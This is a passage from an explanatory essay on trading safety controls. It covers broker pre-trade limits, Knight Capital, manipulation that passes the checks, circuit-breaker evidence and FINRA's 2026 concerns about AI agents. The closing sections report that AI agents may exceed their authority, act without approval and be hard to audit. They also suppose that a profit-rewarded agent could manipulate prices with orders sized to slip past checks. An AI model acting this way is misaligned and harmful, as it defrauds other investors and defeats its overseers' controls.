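A program can easily add up a firm's positions in shares and dollars without knowing why the firm bought anything, so the safety layer can be far simpler than the trading strategy. Orders reach an exchange only through brokers that have access to it, which makes the broker connection an obvious place for the layer. The Knight Capital failure shows that the layer has to come after the last program that can create an order.

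Rejecting an order is usually a good fallback because it leaves the firm's positions unchanged. Trading therefore comes close to meeting several of the conditions behind the Simplex proof, including a measurable state and a fallback that takes effect in time. The fallback is weaker when the positions are already dangerous. When SMARS stopped, Knight still had $6.65 billion of positions, which it could reduce only by trading again.

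Exchanges can cancel some mistaken trades, as they did with the 5,000 options trades. But CME cancelled none of the futures trades made during its late halts, and a firm cannot count on an exchange to cancel a trade that the other party made in good faith.

### What the controls do not catch

An order can pass every check and still be part of a fraud. In a wash sale, a trader buys from and sells to themselves to make a stock look more actively traded than it is. In marking the close, a trader places orders at the end of the day to influence the closing price. Each order may be small, reasonably priced and well within the trader's credit. The orders are manipulative because of their purpose, or because of a pattern across several accounts. A false refund claim gets past the shop's safety layer for the same reason. The SEC requires brokers to receive reports of trades immediately, but they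 can search for manipulation later.

The limits also protect the broker better than they protect anyone else. Knight's trades made up more than half of the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%, so some other investors got worse prices and others got better ones. A capital limit would have reduced this disruption by stopping the orders sooner, but nobody sets a broker's limit according to the losses its mistakes might cause other investors.

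### Whether halts calm selling or hasten it

Investors know which thresholds trigger a trading halt, and an investor who expects a halt may sell early for fear of being unable to sell during it. If enough investors do this, they cause the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Robot engineers do not have this problem, since an arm does not speed up because it is about to be stopped.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled a market with and without a trading halt. In the model, prices become more volatile near the threshold that triggers a halt, which makes a halt more likely. In S&P 500 futures trading from 2013 to 2020, they found that volatility and trading rose as the market approached a threshold. This fits the model, although the bad news behind a large fall could also explain some of the rise.

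The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. The index fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 and 12.18% on 16 March, stopping short of the next threshold each time. The group also found that prices were steadier after trading resumed, and concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, likewise found that selling pressure eased after the halts, and that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before them. Both studies come from organisations that run or use these markets, and neither can show what would have happened without a halt.

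*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed effects from the same events. Immediately after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made trading more expensive. But the halts brought in buyers, especially for the stocks that had fallen furthest, and the study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market.

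China fared much worse with trading halts. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that in January 2016 China introduced a halt triggered by a 5% fall. The market reached that threshold on two of the first four trading days, and China quickly abolished the halt. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. Hui Chen told Vereckey that a threshold should be wider in a market that normally moves more. He also saw no obvious sign that the US market had stopped functioning in March 2020, and thought it would probably have been fine without the halts.

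The American evidence comes from only four halts in ten days. Three of them came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush towards the threshold. This evidence suggests that a distant threshold does little harm, but it is too limited to show whether the halts helped. The Chinese case is stronger evidence against setting the threshold too close to normal price movements.

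### AI agents at brokers

The market access rule applies to every order under a broker's identifier, so it would also cover orders that a language model chose. FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, added material on generative AI to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*, FINRA warns that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed their intended authority, mishandle sensitive data and be difficult to audit.

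The law firm Snell & Wilmer interprets FINRA's 2026 oversight report as changing a member firm's duties to supervise and keep records once an AI system can take action (*FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI*, 2025). FINRA is still gathering information. In a later post, FINRA executive Greg Ruppert asked brokers how they were approaching the technology (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*).

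FINRA also lists poorly designed rewards among the risks. An agent rewarded only for profit might learn to manipulate prices with orders each small enough to pass the broker's checks. A credit limit would restrict how much it could trade, but detecting the manipulation would still depend on brokers' post-trade surveillance.
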